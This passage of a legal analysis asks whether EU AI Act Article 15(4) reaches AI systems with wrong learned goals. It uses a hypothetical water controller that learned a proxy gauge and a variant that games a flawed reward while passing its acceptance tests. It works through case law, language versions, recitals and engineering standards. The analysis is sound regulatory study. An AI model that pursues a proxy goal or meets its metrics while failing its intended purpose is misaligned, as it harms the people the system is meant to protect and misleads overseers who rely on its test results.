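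These rules, however, were designed to stop providers from using vague language to avoid the high-risk category, and the triage system is already in that category. Vague language can bring more uses within the Act while making it harder to show that the system has failed at any of them. The draft guidelines deal only with classification, and the Commission plans separate ones on complying with the requirements. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) reports that the classification guidelines will not be final until the end of 2026.

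When a tool has many uses, a vague purpose may also change who is responsible for that purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it, and may therefore take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. The argument is strongest when the original provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses and a hospital uses the tool for triage anyway. The hospital has then changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider, so its own description of the system sets the standard. If the original provider advertised the tool for almost anything, the draft guidelines suggest that triage was already part of the intended purpose.

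The provider would also find it hard to keep the triage system's purpose vague everywhere. Its sales page may promise that doctors will see the sickest patients first, and Article 3(12) makes that promise part of the intended purpose. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare an accuracy metric, and a metric such as agreement with senior nurses' urgency ratings shows what the system is supposed to do. In medicine, "triage" ordinarily means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A court that read the documents together would probably conclude that a system favouring quick discharges did not achieve its intended purpose.

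The case would be harder for the court if the system ranked patients by how much a delay would harm them. That is also a reasonable way to judge urgency, and it can produce a different order from a ranking by risk of death. Unless the documents specify which ranking is intended, the system achieves its stated purpose either way, even if its developers wanted only one of them. In cases like this, a vague purpose does reduce the provider's legal exposure.

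A provider could instead narrow the intended purpose. The water company might limit its controller to networks in which every district's pressure follows the central gauge. Use on the extended network would then fall outside that purpose. It might still be "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under Article 3(13), but the definition of performance does not cover misuse. An honest limit also protects the public, because the utility would be warned to have the controller checked before extending the network.

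But the company can write such a precise limit only if it knows which proxy the controller has learned, and a company that knew this would probably retrain the controller. Without that knowledge, it would have to exclude every network that differed from its simulation in any way, and few utilities could use the product. The company could instead state that the controller's purpose is to hold the central gauge steady. The controller's goal would then be correct by definition, but the company could no longer sell the controller as protection for the city's districts.

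## Do the words "errors, faults or inconsistencies" cover a wrong goal?

The Act defines none of these words, so a court would have to interpret them. A national court that is unsure how to interpret an EU law can ask the Court of Justice, and must follow its answer. The Court has not yet had such a case about Article 15, but it has a settled method for interpreting legislation, and both sides in a dispute over the water controller would have to use that method in their arguments.

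### How the Court of Justice interprets undefined words

In *Merck* (1983), the Court held that it must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. Undefined words take their everyday meaning, subject to context and purpose. The Court applied this approach in *easyCar* (2005). Consumers who bought services at a distance normally had a right to cancel, but "transport services" were exempt. A car-hire company claimed the exemption, and the Court agreed, even though the company's customers did their own driving. The exemption protected businesses that lose money when customers cancel late, which includes car-hire companies as well as airlines.

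A term in an EU law also normally has one meaning throughout the Union, as the Court held in *Ekro* (1984). Nolte and colleagues start from the same principle of "autonomous" interpretation. A German court therefore can't settle what a fault is by consulting German product law or a machine-learning textbook.

Every official-language version of the Act is equally authentic under *CILFIT* (1982), so an argument from the English text alone is incomplete. If the versions differ, the Court must look to the purpose and general scheme of the law under *Bouchereau* (1977). For example, *Stauder* (1969) concerned cheap butter for people on welfare. The German and Dutch texts required a coupon with the buyer's name, while the French and Italian texts required only a coupon that could be traced to an individual. The Court chose the less burdensome requirement because it was enough to prevent abuse.

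In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that nobody can rely on a recital to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. The Court may also consider how a provision came about, as it did in *Wightman* (2018) when it decided that the United Kingdom could withdraw its notice to leave the EU.

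### The English, French and German words

Article 15(4) lists the same three problems in each language, but the words do not match exactly.

| English | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| errors | *erreurs* | *Fehler* |
| faults | *défaillances* | *Störungen* |
| inconsistencies | *incohérences* | *Unstimmigkeiten* |

The German *Fehler* is broader than "error" and can mean a mistake, a fault or a defect. Recital 9 of the German text, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), cites the EU's 1985 directive on liability for *fehlerhafte Produkte*, or defective products. A product can have a defective design even when every part works as designed, so a German reader could reasonably call a wrong goal a *Fehler*. But the English and French texts use a separate word for "defective", so it is risky to rely much on this connection.

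The languages differ most in the second row. In English, a fault can sit unnoticed in a machine for years, like bad wiring that has not yet started a fire. The French *défaillance* is a failure, the moment when something stops working as it should. Hub France IA, a French association for the AI industry, uses the same word when it explains the Article to companies. The German *Störung* is a disturbance or malfunction that interrupts normal operation. In English, the water controller arguably had a fault on the day the company sold it. In French, there was no *défaillance* until two districts lost their protection, and in German someone would have to identify what had disturbed the controller.

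The third row matters if the problem lies in the controller's surroundings. An *incohérence* suggests that the parts of one thing do not fit together. An *Unstimmigkeit* is a discrepancy, such as one between the cash in a till and the receipts, so the word can more easily describe a mismatch between two separate things.

These differences matter less in practice than they first appear to. The Article, as the European Commission publishes it, requires resilience to problems that "may occur", so a provider has to prepare for them before they happen. Even if only a *défaillance* counts, the provider must consider when it sells the system whether one could occur later.

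### Two versions of the controller

The original controller learned its wrong goal from a correct reward, and protected all ten districts until the utility extended the network.

We also need to test the wording against a goal that was wrong from the start. Suppose the company had rewarded the controller only for keeping the gauge steady, in a simulation that copied the city's network exactly. In this city, two districts have always had their own main, and their pressure has never followed the gauge. The controller neglects them in the simulation and then in the city. The company doesn't notice because its acceptance test covers only the gauge. This is specification gaming, with no shift between training and use. We can call this version the gauge-only controller.

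### A wrong goal as a fault within the system

The simplest argument for covering both controllers is that the wrong goal is itself a fault. In everyday English, a car can have a design fault even if the factory built it exactly to plan. A learned goal is also literally "within the system", because it results from the numerical settings that training produced. Article 15(4) does not limit faults to broken hardware or coding mistakes. Such a limit would be strange in a law about software that learns, since much of what a learned system does is not written in its code.

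AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising artificial intelligence, uses the words broadly in its guide to the robustness requirement, last revised in December 2025. The glossary does not define "error" or "fault", but the guide advises providers to set up panels of people with different backgrounds to predict "inconsistencies in the design or implementation of the system" that may have unintended consequences. It also distinguishes a deployer's misuse from "system errors", in which the system is too inflexible to meet the deployer's needs, and from "context errors", in which it relies on wrong assumptions about the deployer. Either kind of error can occur without anything breaking, and the controller's dependence on one gauge resembles both.

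The same part of the guide mentions the difficulty of controlling "the values of the resulting artificial agent" and recommends designing for safe failure, which depends less on that control. The passage is hard to follow and does not discuss goals learned in training. But it appears in AESIA's advice on errors, faults and inconsistencies, so the agency evidently did not think those words covered only breakdowns. The guide is not binding, and AESIA presents it as practical advice that neither replaces nor develops the law.

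It makes sense to treat the wrong goal as a fault in one component and to ask whether the whole system is resilient to it, because Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, which usually contains more than the trained model. A provider would reply that resilience to a fault means continuing to work in spite of it, and that no system can work in spite of its own goal. But the company could add a simple, separately programmed check that monitors the pressure in every district and takes over the valves when it leaves the safe range. The system would then protect the public even though the trained model still had the wrong goal.

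The breadth of this interpretation is a bigger problem. If a fault is anything in a system that defeats the provider's purpose, almost every wrong answer results from one. A tumour detector that misses a rare cancer would have a fault even if the cancer didn't show on its scans. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness separately, so it would be hard to say what the accuracy requirement adds. Supporters of the interpretation can answer that the two requirements may overlap, and that the duty to be "as resilient as possible" already excuses what a provider can't prevent. A court would probably still want a way to distinguish a fault from ordinary imperfection. It could look for systematic mistakes, such as the controller's consistent neglect of the same two districts, rather than scattered ones.

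If a court accepted this interpretation, Article 15 would cover both controllers from the day of sale, whatever caused the wrong goal and whenever it became visible.

### The changed environment as the inconsistency

Another argument is that an "inconsistency" occurred in the controller's environment. That environment includes the city's water network, because Recital 12 of the Act's German text describes environments as the contexts in which AI systems operate. After the extension, the pressure in two districts no longer agreed with the gauge. A resilient controller would have kept all ten districts safe despite this inconsistency.

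Under this interpretation, nobody has to prove what goal the controller learned. An inspector needs to show only that the conditions changed, that the intended purpose covered the new conditions, and that the controller failed under them. The wrong goal explains the failure but is not part of the legal test. This would make an authority's work much easier, because a learned goal can be hard to identify even in a simple game, as experiments such as the permeable wall in CoinRun show.

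It also fits the way engineers commonly use the word "robustness". AESIA says one aim of robustness is to preserve the accuracy a system achieved in training and testing, especially on inputs within the system's domain that were absent from the training data. An extended network is such a case if the company sold its controller for growing cities. The agency also warns that input data may enter "unexpected domain spaces" and asks providers to monitor the data for changes, even if the system no longer learns.

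The argument is weakest on the word "inconsistency". "Errors" and "faults" both describe something that has gone wrong, and a court might expect "inconsistency" to do the same. But nothing has gone wrong when a utility builds a new water main as planned and it works. The German *Störungen* makes this objection a little stronger, since building a main does not disturb the network in any ordinary sense.

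The inconsistency must also occur "within" the system or its environment, and a difference between the simulation and the city is not within either. In this example the requirement can still be met, because the real network is no longer uniform, with eight districts that follow the gauge and two that do not. But if the utility had rebuilt everything and no district followed the gauge any more, the network would be uniform again and the controller would fail in all ten districts. A rule that covered the failure in two districts but not in ten would be absurd. A court that adopted this interpretation would therefore have to define an inconsistency as a mismatch with the conditions of training. *Unstimmigkeit* can easily have that meaning, "inconsistency" can with some effort, and *incohérence* only with difficulty.

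If its intended purpose included extended networks, the original controller would be covered under that definition. Like the lifeboat that would sink in high waves, it lacked resilience before the utility changed anything. The gauge-only controller would not be covered, because the city matches the simulation in every respect, and the controller would have neglected the same two districts in training. Those districts could be called inconsistent with the gauge, but they had always been so, as a normal and permanent feature of the network.

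### Resilience as protection from disturbance

A company defending itself would focus on the word "resilient". Something is resilient if it withstands a disturbance or recovers from it. A bridge that leads to the wrong island can still be resilient to wind. On this view, Article 15(4) protects a system's function from disturbance and does not cover a wrong goal, which is a defect in the function itself.

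Nolte and colleagues support this view. They interpret robustness as protection against unintentional disruption of a system's performance, and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate interference. On that reading, the robustness requirement does not cover a system that pursues the wrong goal when nothing has disrupted its performance.

The rest of paragraph 4 supports the same reading. Redundancy, the one technique it names, is most useful when a part breaks. If the company installed a second copy of its controller, both copies would hold the gauge steady and neglect the same two districts. The only worked example in AESIA's advice on errors is also conventional. A system that ranks employees for promotion may lack information about some of them because one of its data sources has a problem. The provider responds by adding alerts about incomplete records and a second ranking that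 estimates the missing information. The example assumes that the system ranks people by the right qualities.

The lawmakers also used broader language elsewhere in the Act. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and Recital 110 mentions alignment with human intent in connection with general-purpose models. The lawmakers could have used similar language in Article 15(4) if they had wanted it to cover unexpected performance or misalignment.

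A provider could also argue from legal certainty, because it can be fined for breaching its obligations. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a pipe cartel, the Court accepted that judges may clarify a rule over time, but not that an authority may punish someone under a new interpretation that was not reasonably foreseeable. The provider could say that it read "errors, faults or inconsistencies" as most engineers would and found nothing about goals. This argument is stronger against the first fine than against an order to fix the controller. An authority could weaken it for later cases by publishing its interpretation in advance.

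Taken at face value, this view would exclude both controllers. Each one pursues its goal without disturbance, and no component needs protection from anything.

But that result depends on what the controller's function is. The Act measures performance against the intended purpose, so the company may not substitute the goal that the controller happened to learn. The controller's function is to keep the pressure safe in ten districts, and nothing is wrong with it. The controller performed this function in all ten districts before the extension, but in only eight afterwards. This was an unintentional disruption of performance, which is what robustness protects against according to Nolte and colleagues. If we combine their account with the Act's definition of performance, the original controller falls within Article 15.

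Unlike the original controller, the gauge-only controller never protected the two districts, so nothing disrupted its performance there. The company's argument holds for this controller, because resilience cannot preserve an ability that the system never had. The comparison to a bridge to the wrong island fits it well, but it doesn't fit the original, which resembles a bridge that reached the right island until the river changed course.

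### What Recital 75 adds

Recital 75 describes the result that the lawmakers wanted to avoid by requiring resilience to the problems listed in the Article. Its English text, which AESIA quotes, attributes "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" to limitations of the system or its surroundings, such as errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations.

This describes the original controller well. Leaving two districts without safe water pressure is harmful behaviour, and it results from a limitation within the system, which learned to rely on one gauge because its training included no district that behaved differently. The gauge-only controller fits too, since its reward limited what it could learn. The recital does not require that anything break, or that the system first work correctly and then stop.

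The recital gives the most support to the argument that a wrong goal is a fault. "Fault" might be read to mean only a breakdown, but the recital rules out that reading by classing faults as one kind of limitation. Using the recital this way is consistent with *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, because "fault" can mean a flaw in design even without the recital.

Relying on "unexpected situations" is riskier because the phrase appears only in the recital. It would cover the new main without any argument about what an inconsistency is. But the recital's list is open, since it begins with "e.g.", while the Article's list is not. Under *Casa Fleischhandels*, a court could not simply add a fourth item to the Article, and could use the phrase only as a reason to interpret "inconsistencies" broadly.

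The drafting history shows that the omission means little. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already listed three items in the Article and added a fourth, "unexpected situations", only in the recital. Parliament and the Council therefore did not delete the phrase from the binding text, and a provider cannot claim that the lawmakers considered and rejected it.

The lawmakers did change the recital, which in the 2021 version required resilience against "risks connected to the limitations of the system" and in the final version refers to harmful or undesirable behaviour instead. In the Article itself, they changed "resilient" to "as resilient as possible" and added the sentence on technical and organisational measures, but they kept "errors, faults or inconsistencies". This history gives some support to an interpretation based on how a system behaves. It does not show that anyone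 was considering systems with wrong goals, and lawmakers who wanted a major extension of the duty would more naturally have put it in the Article.

### The 2019 guidelines and Recital 27

The expert group's 2019 guidelines require AI systems to "reliably behave as intended" and extend this requirement to potential changes in a system's operating environment. Both parts apply to the original controller, which did not behave as the company intended and showed this when its environment changed. The gauge-only controller fails the first part even if its environment stays the same.

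Under Recital 7 of the Act's German text, the common rules for high-risk systems should take these voluntary guidelines into account. A court could therefore consult the guidelines when it decides what robustness means.

Recital 27 weakens the connection. It summarises the group's seven principles, calls them non-binding, and describes technical robustness as "robustness in the case of problems" together with resilience against attempts to alter a system for unlawful use. It also includes minimising unintended harm, but does not mention behaving as intended. "Problems" is broad enough to include a wrong goal, but the phrase could also mean protecting a sound system from something that goes wrong.

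In 2023, Parliament proposed turning these principles into a general article of the Act. The final text has them only in Recital 27, so a provider would argue that the lawmakers refused to make them binding. However, Parliament's article would have applied to every AI system, including harmless ones. Rejecting such a wide duty is compatible with a demanding interpretation of the requirements for high-risk systems. The rejection confirms that Recital 27 cannot create an obligation by itself, which was already clear from the case law, but it does not change the meaning of "fault".

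### Do "model flaws" help?

Paragraph 5 requires measures against "model flaws" where appropriate. Nolte and colleagues read this phrase narrowly, as part of the rules on cybersecurity, which deal with attacks by outsiders. Read alone, the phrase seems the best fit for a wrong goal, since a model that has learned to rely on the wrong gauge surely has a flaw. But if it included every shortcoming of a model, paragraph 5 would also regulate accidents, and cybersecurity could no longer be separated from the robustness that paragraph 4 requires.

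A wrong goal can still matter under the narrow reading if an attacker could use it. An intruder who learned that the controller follows one gauge could falsify that gauge's readings to influence the valves in all ten districts. A controller that properly used readings from every district would be harder to manipulate. The company would then have to treat the controller's dependence on the gauge as a vulnerability, even before anyone had attacked it. But paragraph 5 would require protection against the intruder, not against the utility's new main, so the company might secure the gauge and leave the goal unchanged.

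### Which interpretation would the Court choose?

The Court would probably find that Article 15(4) applies to the original controller. The everyday meaning of "fault" allows this reading, *Fehler* allows it easily, and the loss of protection in two districts is a *défaillance* that the company should have prepared for. Recital 75 supports the same result, and the strongest argument against it becomes much weaker once the Court defines the controller's function by its intended purpose. The Court could reach this result without describing the controller as having a goal, by saying that reliance on a single gauge was a fault within the system and that the extension of the network exposed it.

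The Act's objectives also favour this result. Recital 1 of the German text by the European Parliament and Council lists two aims, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Because of the second aim, and because Recital 8 calls for clear rules, the Court would have to give some weight to what providers can foresee. But a provider of learned systems can foresee that a pattern learned in training may not hold in use. If robustness covered broken sensors and corrupted files but not this kind of failure, it would leave out one of the main ways learned software differs from other machinery.

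A company could cite *Stauder* to argue for the least burdensome meaning that the language versions allow. In *Stauder*, however, the lighter requirement still achieved the law's aim. Here, a narrow interpretation would leave two districts with unsafe water pressure unless another part of the Act covered the problem. The duty to manage risks under Article 9 might cover it. That possibility makes a narrow interpretation less dangerous and gives a cautious court some reason to prefer one.

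The gauge-only controller is much harder to decide. Its environment did not change and nothing disrupted its performance, so the company's liability under paragraph 4 depends almost entirely on whether a badly chosen reward, and the goal that follows from it, is a "fault". Recital 75 supports reading "fault" that way, but the word "resilient" does not fit that reading well. The Court might avoid the question by finding that a controller that has never protected two of its ten districts lacks an appropriate level of accuracy under paragraph 1.

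If the Court did have to decide, it would have a good reason to treat both goals as faults. A narrow interpretation of "fault" would excuse the company that chose the wrong reward under paragraph 4, while holding responsible the company that gave its controller the right one. Yet the first company made the more obvious mistake, and the residents of the two districts are equally badly off. This may not be enough to overcome the ordinary meaning of "resilience".

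## How do engineers define a fault, and does a wrong goal fit?

Article 15 uses several words that are also technical terms in safety engineering, including "error", "fault", "robustness" and "resilient". The lawmakers did not adopt any of the engineering definitions, but a court may still hear a lot about them, because the witnesses who explain why a water controller went wrong will probably be engineers.

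The Court of Justice would not have to follow engineers' definitions, because it starts from a term's everyday meaning, context and purpose. Article 15(4) also does not match the best-known technical scheme, in which a fault causes an error and an error can cause a failure. The English text lists errors and faults but not failures, while the French text lists *erreurs* (errors) and *défaillances* (failures) but not faults. Lawmakers adopting that scheme would be unlikely to pick different parts of it in different languages. Engineers also disagree about whether a fault has to be something abnormal, which matters a great deal in deciding whether a wrong goal is a fault.

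### From fault to failure

The scheme of faults, errors and failures comes from dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets it out, following more than twenty years of work on a common terminology. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a failure occurs when the service it delivers departs from that function. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

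Suppose a programmer types the wrong pressure limit into a pump's software. The wrong number is a fault, and it stays dormant until the program uses it. When the program reads the number and calculates the wrong moment to switch off, the program's state contains an error. If the pump then runs for too long, it has failed. If another routine overwrites the result before the pump acts on it, the error causes no failure.

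Nothing in this example has broken, but Avižienis and colleagues count more than worn-out hardware as a fault. They also include "development faults", which enter a system while people are building it. Some are mistakes that the developers don't notice. Others are deliberate decisions, such as a compromise to save money, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

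A specification can contain faults too, such as an omission or an unwarranted assumption. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's function, not its specification. So if a system does exactly what its specification requires but the result is unacceptable to its users, the system has failed and the specification was at fault. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", since somebody has to judge what the function was.

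Their classification also distinguishes a system that halts from one that keeps working but delivers the wrong content, with or without a warning. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal would usually fail by delivering the wrong content without a warning.

### Where is the fault in the water controller?

The controller's function is to protect all ten districts, so the loss of protection in two is a partial failure. The error comes just before the failure, when the controller calculates valve settings that suit the central gauge but not those two districts. The fault that caused the error is less obvious.

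The simulation used for training was accurate for the network as it then stood. But every district in it followed the gauge, so the controller was never trained on a case in which holding the gauge steady was the wrong thing to do. This made the training data defective only as preparation for other networks. If the company meant the controller to work in them, leaving out such cases was a fault of omission.

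The training process is a weaker candidate for the fault. The training software had no bug. It searched for a way to earn a high reward, and it would be odd to call it faulty for finding a simple pattern that worked in every example. The company might have wanted a process that produces controllers that also work outside the simulation, but no known training method guarantees that.

The learned parameters, which determine how the controller turns pressure readings into valve movements, fit the definition best. They are inside the system, they were there on the day of sale, and they directly cause the wrong calculation. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault by what it causes, and they let an analysis stop at any component whose inner structure is impossible to discern or of no interest. The trained model as a whole can be that component, so the definition can apply even if nobody can point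 to the wrong number because the same parameters also make the controller good at its job.

The company may also have omitted a requirement. If it had required the controller to cope when a district stops following the gauge, its engineers would probably have varied the simulation and found the problem.

Dependability engineers can identify more than one of these as a fault, because in their scheme a failure at one stage can become a fault at the next, including when one system creates another. The missing requirement led to a uniform simulation, which led to the wrong parameters. Those parameters lay dormant until the new main activated them. The main need not be a fault, because Avižienis and colleagues allow ordinary environmental conditions to activate a dormant fault. An authority that took this approach would not have to argue that something was wrong with the utility's pipes.

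The fault's location matters more to a lawyer, because Article 15(4) covers only problems within the system or its environment. The simulation and the missing requirement are in neither, since both stay with the company when it delivers the controller. The argument that the controller has a fault is therefore strongest if the fault is in the learned parameters. The other candidates then explain how the fault got there.

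### What is the specification of a learned system?

Engineers can write down what an ordinary program should do and check the code against that description. They often use machine learning because they can't write a complete description, so they supply examples or a reward instead. This makes it unclear what the finished system has to match.

The answer determines whether the original controller, which had a correct reward, and the gauge-only controller, which had a flawed one, have failed.

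| What counts as the specification | Original controller | Gauge-only controller |
|---|---|---|
| A high reward in the simulation | Complies | Complies |
| A high reward in the city as well | Fails after the extension | Complies |
| Safe pressure in all ten districts, as the company's documents promise | Fails after the extension | Fails from the first day |

Few engineers would accept the first specification, because any system that did well in training would then be free of faults, however badly it did afterwards. The second is more sensible, but it doesn't allow for a fault in the reward itself. Avižienis and colleagues would use the third, since they judge failure by the intended function. The badly chosen reward is then a development fault, whether the engineers overlooked the two districts or used the gauge because it was cheaper.

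The AI Act's definition of performance points to the third specification too. Because the definition relies on the provider's documents, it removes some of the subjectivity that Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge.

Dependability engineering thus supports treating both wrong goals as faults. It also helps with the word "resilient", which was the main obstacle to covering the gauge-only controller. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault tolerance" to mean avoiding failures despite faults, including faults present from the start. They explain that identical copies do not protect a system against a design fault that recurs under the same conditions, so the copies have to perform the same function through separate designs. The redundancy that Article 15(4) names can therefore protect against design faults as well as broken parts. A separately programmed check on the valves would be one example.

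### Is this definition too broad?

If a fault is whatever caused an error, the tumour detector that misses a rare cancer also has a fault. Avižienis and colleagues accept that systems usually fail. They call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so they limit what they demand of a system without narrowing the word "fault". The phrases "appropriate level" and "as resilient as possible" can limit what Article 15 demands in the same way.

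Article 15(4), the paragraph on robustness, expressly includes problems within the system, so it cannot be using the word as Avižienis and colleagues do. They define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. That definition would help the provider, because the learned parameters are internal and the controller would then have a fault but not a robustness problem. A draft standard on system resilience from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2024) also mentions "internal system faults and defects".

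### A fault as an abnormal condition

Functional safety is a narrower field that deals with dangers that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it for road vehicles as ISO 26262, whose first part is *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018).

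ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause all or part of a system to fail, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for safety-analysis software. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, adds that the condition can concern hardware or software. A typical example, from *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES* by the engineering company eInfochips, is a relay with an open circuit.

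"Abnormal" has to mean a departure from how the product should have been, because a fault can be present in every unit. ISO 26262 covers "systematic" failures, which come from the way people designed or built a system, as well as random hardware failures. A programming bug can cause a systematic failure even though every copy of the product has it. Every copy of the controller likewise has the wrong goal, and each is in the condition in which the company trained and shipped it. Whether that condition is abnormal again depends on what the specification was.

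Ansys notes that performing a function "as required" is different from performing it "as specified", so an incorrect specification can lead to a failure. This brings the definition closer to the one used in dependability engineering. Even the gauge-only controller could therefore fail in the functional-safety sense.

The greater difficulty is that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe, and deals with faults that make a vehicle depart from it. Car engineers found that this left out some dangers of automated driving, so they wrote another standard to cover them.

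### When nothing has malfunctioned

That standard is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448. It deals with vehicles that behave dangerously without having any of the faults covered by ISO 26262. The causes include algorithms that cannot handle varied surroundings and algorithms that make unexpected decisions. ISO notes that these causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

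In one example from ISO (2022), an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a highway. This can happen without any component breaking. ISO attributes it to a "functional insufficiency", a weakness that leads to danger when a "triggering condition" activates it. A functional insufficiency closely resembles a dormant fault. For the original controller, the new water main would be the triggering condition.

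There are two kinds of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range. The controller fits this poorly because it can read and regulate all ten districts, and a short retraining would teach it to protect them. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to dangerous behaviour. ISO counts the detailed requirements that engineers derive during development as part of the specification, so a failure to require varied networks in the simulation would qualify. The reward for the gauge-only controller would qualify even more easily.

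ISO has no separate term for a goal that a system has learned by itself. It uses "goals" for parameters of the specified function, such as staying between the lane markings. A wrong goal therefore counts as an insufficiency either because a gap in the specification allowed it or because it produces dangerous behaviour.

### Does the separate category exclude a wrong goal?

A provider could argue from ISO 21448 that engineers would not call a wrong goal a fault. In its overview of the standards, ISO assigns faults in electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262, and the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence to ISO 21448. If a wrong goal were a fault in the usual sense, engineers would not have needed the new term "insufficiency". The provider could add that lawmakers had access to this term, since ISO published a preliminary version of the standard in 2019, two years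 before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission wrote "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and did not add "insufficiencies".

But ISO concedes in the same introduction that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. It treats them separately because they need different measures. The scope of ISO 21448 excludes "faults covered by the ISO 26262 series", which suggests there may be faults that series does not cover. The two standards divide the work between them but do not settle what "fault" means in every context.

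The division also works only because ISO regards the two standards as complementary, whereas Article 15 has no companion article on insufficiencies. A court that read "fault" as ISO 26262 does, and left other failures to a category that the Act never mentions, would adopt half of the car industry's approach to safety without the half designed for learned systems. Recital 75 gives courts a reason to avoid this reading. It refers to "limitations" of the system, and ISO also defines a performance insufficiency as a limitation, although the shared word may be a coincidence.

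The provider's argument is therefore most useful against a first fine, as evidence that a competent engineer could have read "faults" narrowly in good faith. Even then, a water company would be relying on a standard written for road vehicles, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*). That standard is also being revised, and its second edition was still a working draft in July 2026.

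### How ISO and IEC define robustness

A court might find it easier to start from "robustness", whose definition in the international AI vocabulary does not depend on a fault. That vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Engineers commonly quote its definition of robustness in the wording of an earlier ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), which defines it as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". In a note to the definition, ISO/IEC includes both hardware failure and a change of domain among these circumstances. An extended water network is a change of domain.

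Whether the controller maintains its performance depends on what the engineers measure, because ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance only as a "measurable result". The original controller is robust if they measure how steady the gauge is, but not if they measure whether pressure is safe in every district. The Act's definition of performance requires them to measure pressure in the districts. Together, that definition and the ISO/IEC definition of robustness cover the original controller, whether or not its wrong goal counts as a fault.

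They do not cover the gauge-only controller. It has always neglected two districts and still does, so it maintains its level of performance, although that level is bad. Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, refers to functional correctness instead of performance, according to the definition on arc42's software-quality site. That rules out a measure that ignores whether the outputs are right, but a system still only has to maintain its level of correctness.

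ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", which does not obviously cover an objective that arose in training. The Act's definition includes implicit objectives, so a court that used the standard to limit Article 15 would be relying on a narrower definition than the Act's own.

One passage in the 2021 report supports a broad reading of "fault". ISO/IEC writes that systems relying heavily on neural networks "bear built-in malfunctions", which it calls errors that are not simple to fix. Its example is an object-recognition system that can be fooled by inputs designed to mislead it, not a system with a wrong goal. Still, engineers on an international committee used "malfunction" and "error" for something a network had learned, even though no component had failed.

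### Current work on AI and functional safety

ISO and IEC are also trying to bring machine learning into functional safety. Their technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The water controller belongs to the first group, and a separately programmed check on its valves would resemble the second. The certification company Nemko points out that the report offers guidance rather than binding requirements.

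The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is to build on it. The British standards body BSI says the series applies to all types of AI technology, with specific details on machine learning. The first part will contain requirements, including some on terminology. The third part, which gives application examples, was at the committee-draft stage when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

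The new terminology could eventually specify whether a learned goal is a fault. But DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for the first part, states that engineers are to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. So they will probably still treat a fault as an abnormal condition and disagree about what is normal for a system that nobody fully specified. These specifications are separate from the European standards drafted for the AI Act, and following the specifications would not by itself create a presumption that a provider complies with Article 15.

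## Can a system meet its accuracy and robustness figures while pursuing a wrong goal?

A system can meet its accuracy and robustness figures while pursuing a wrong goal, even if the provider measures honestly. The water controller will score high on any test in which the pressure in all ten districts follows the central gauge, because holding the gauge steady then protects everyone. The score would drop only if the testers changed the network and measured the pressure in the districts directly. The AI Act lets the provider choose most of what it measures and under which conditions.

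### What the provider measures and declares

Article 15 sets no figure for accuracy or robustness. It requires the provider to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" but does not specify which metrics are relevant to which product.

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of answers that are correct. In its request to the European standardisation bodies, quoted in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, the Commission uses the word more broadly to mean a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The water company designed its controller to protect ten districts, so a figure for the central gauge alone would not measure accuracy in this sense. The request cannot change what the Act means, but this broader meaning fits the Act's definition of performance.

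A high accuracy figure can still be worthless. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a skin cancer app advertised as detecting melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well while missing every patient who had it.

Other provisions limit the provider's choice of metric. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). The water company therefore can't choose which metric to declare after seeing its test results. It must also explain in its technical documentation why its metrics are appropriate.

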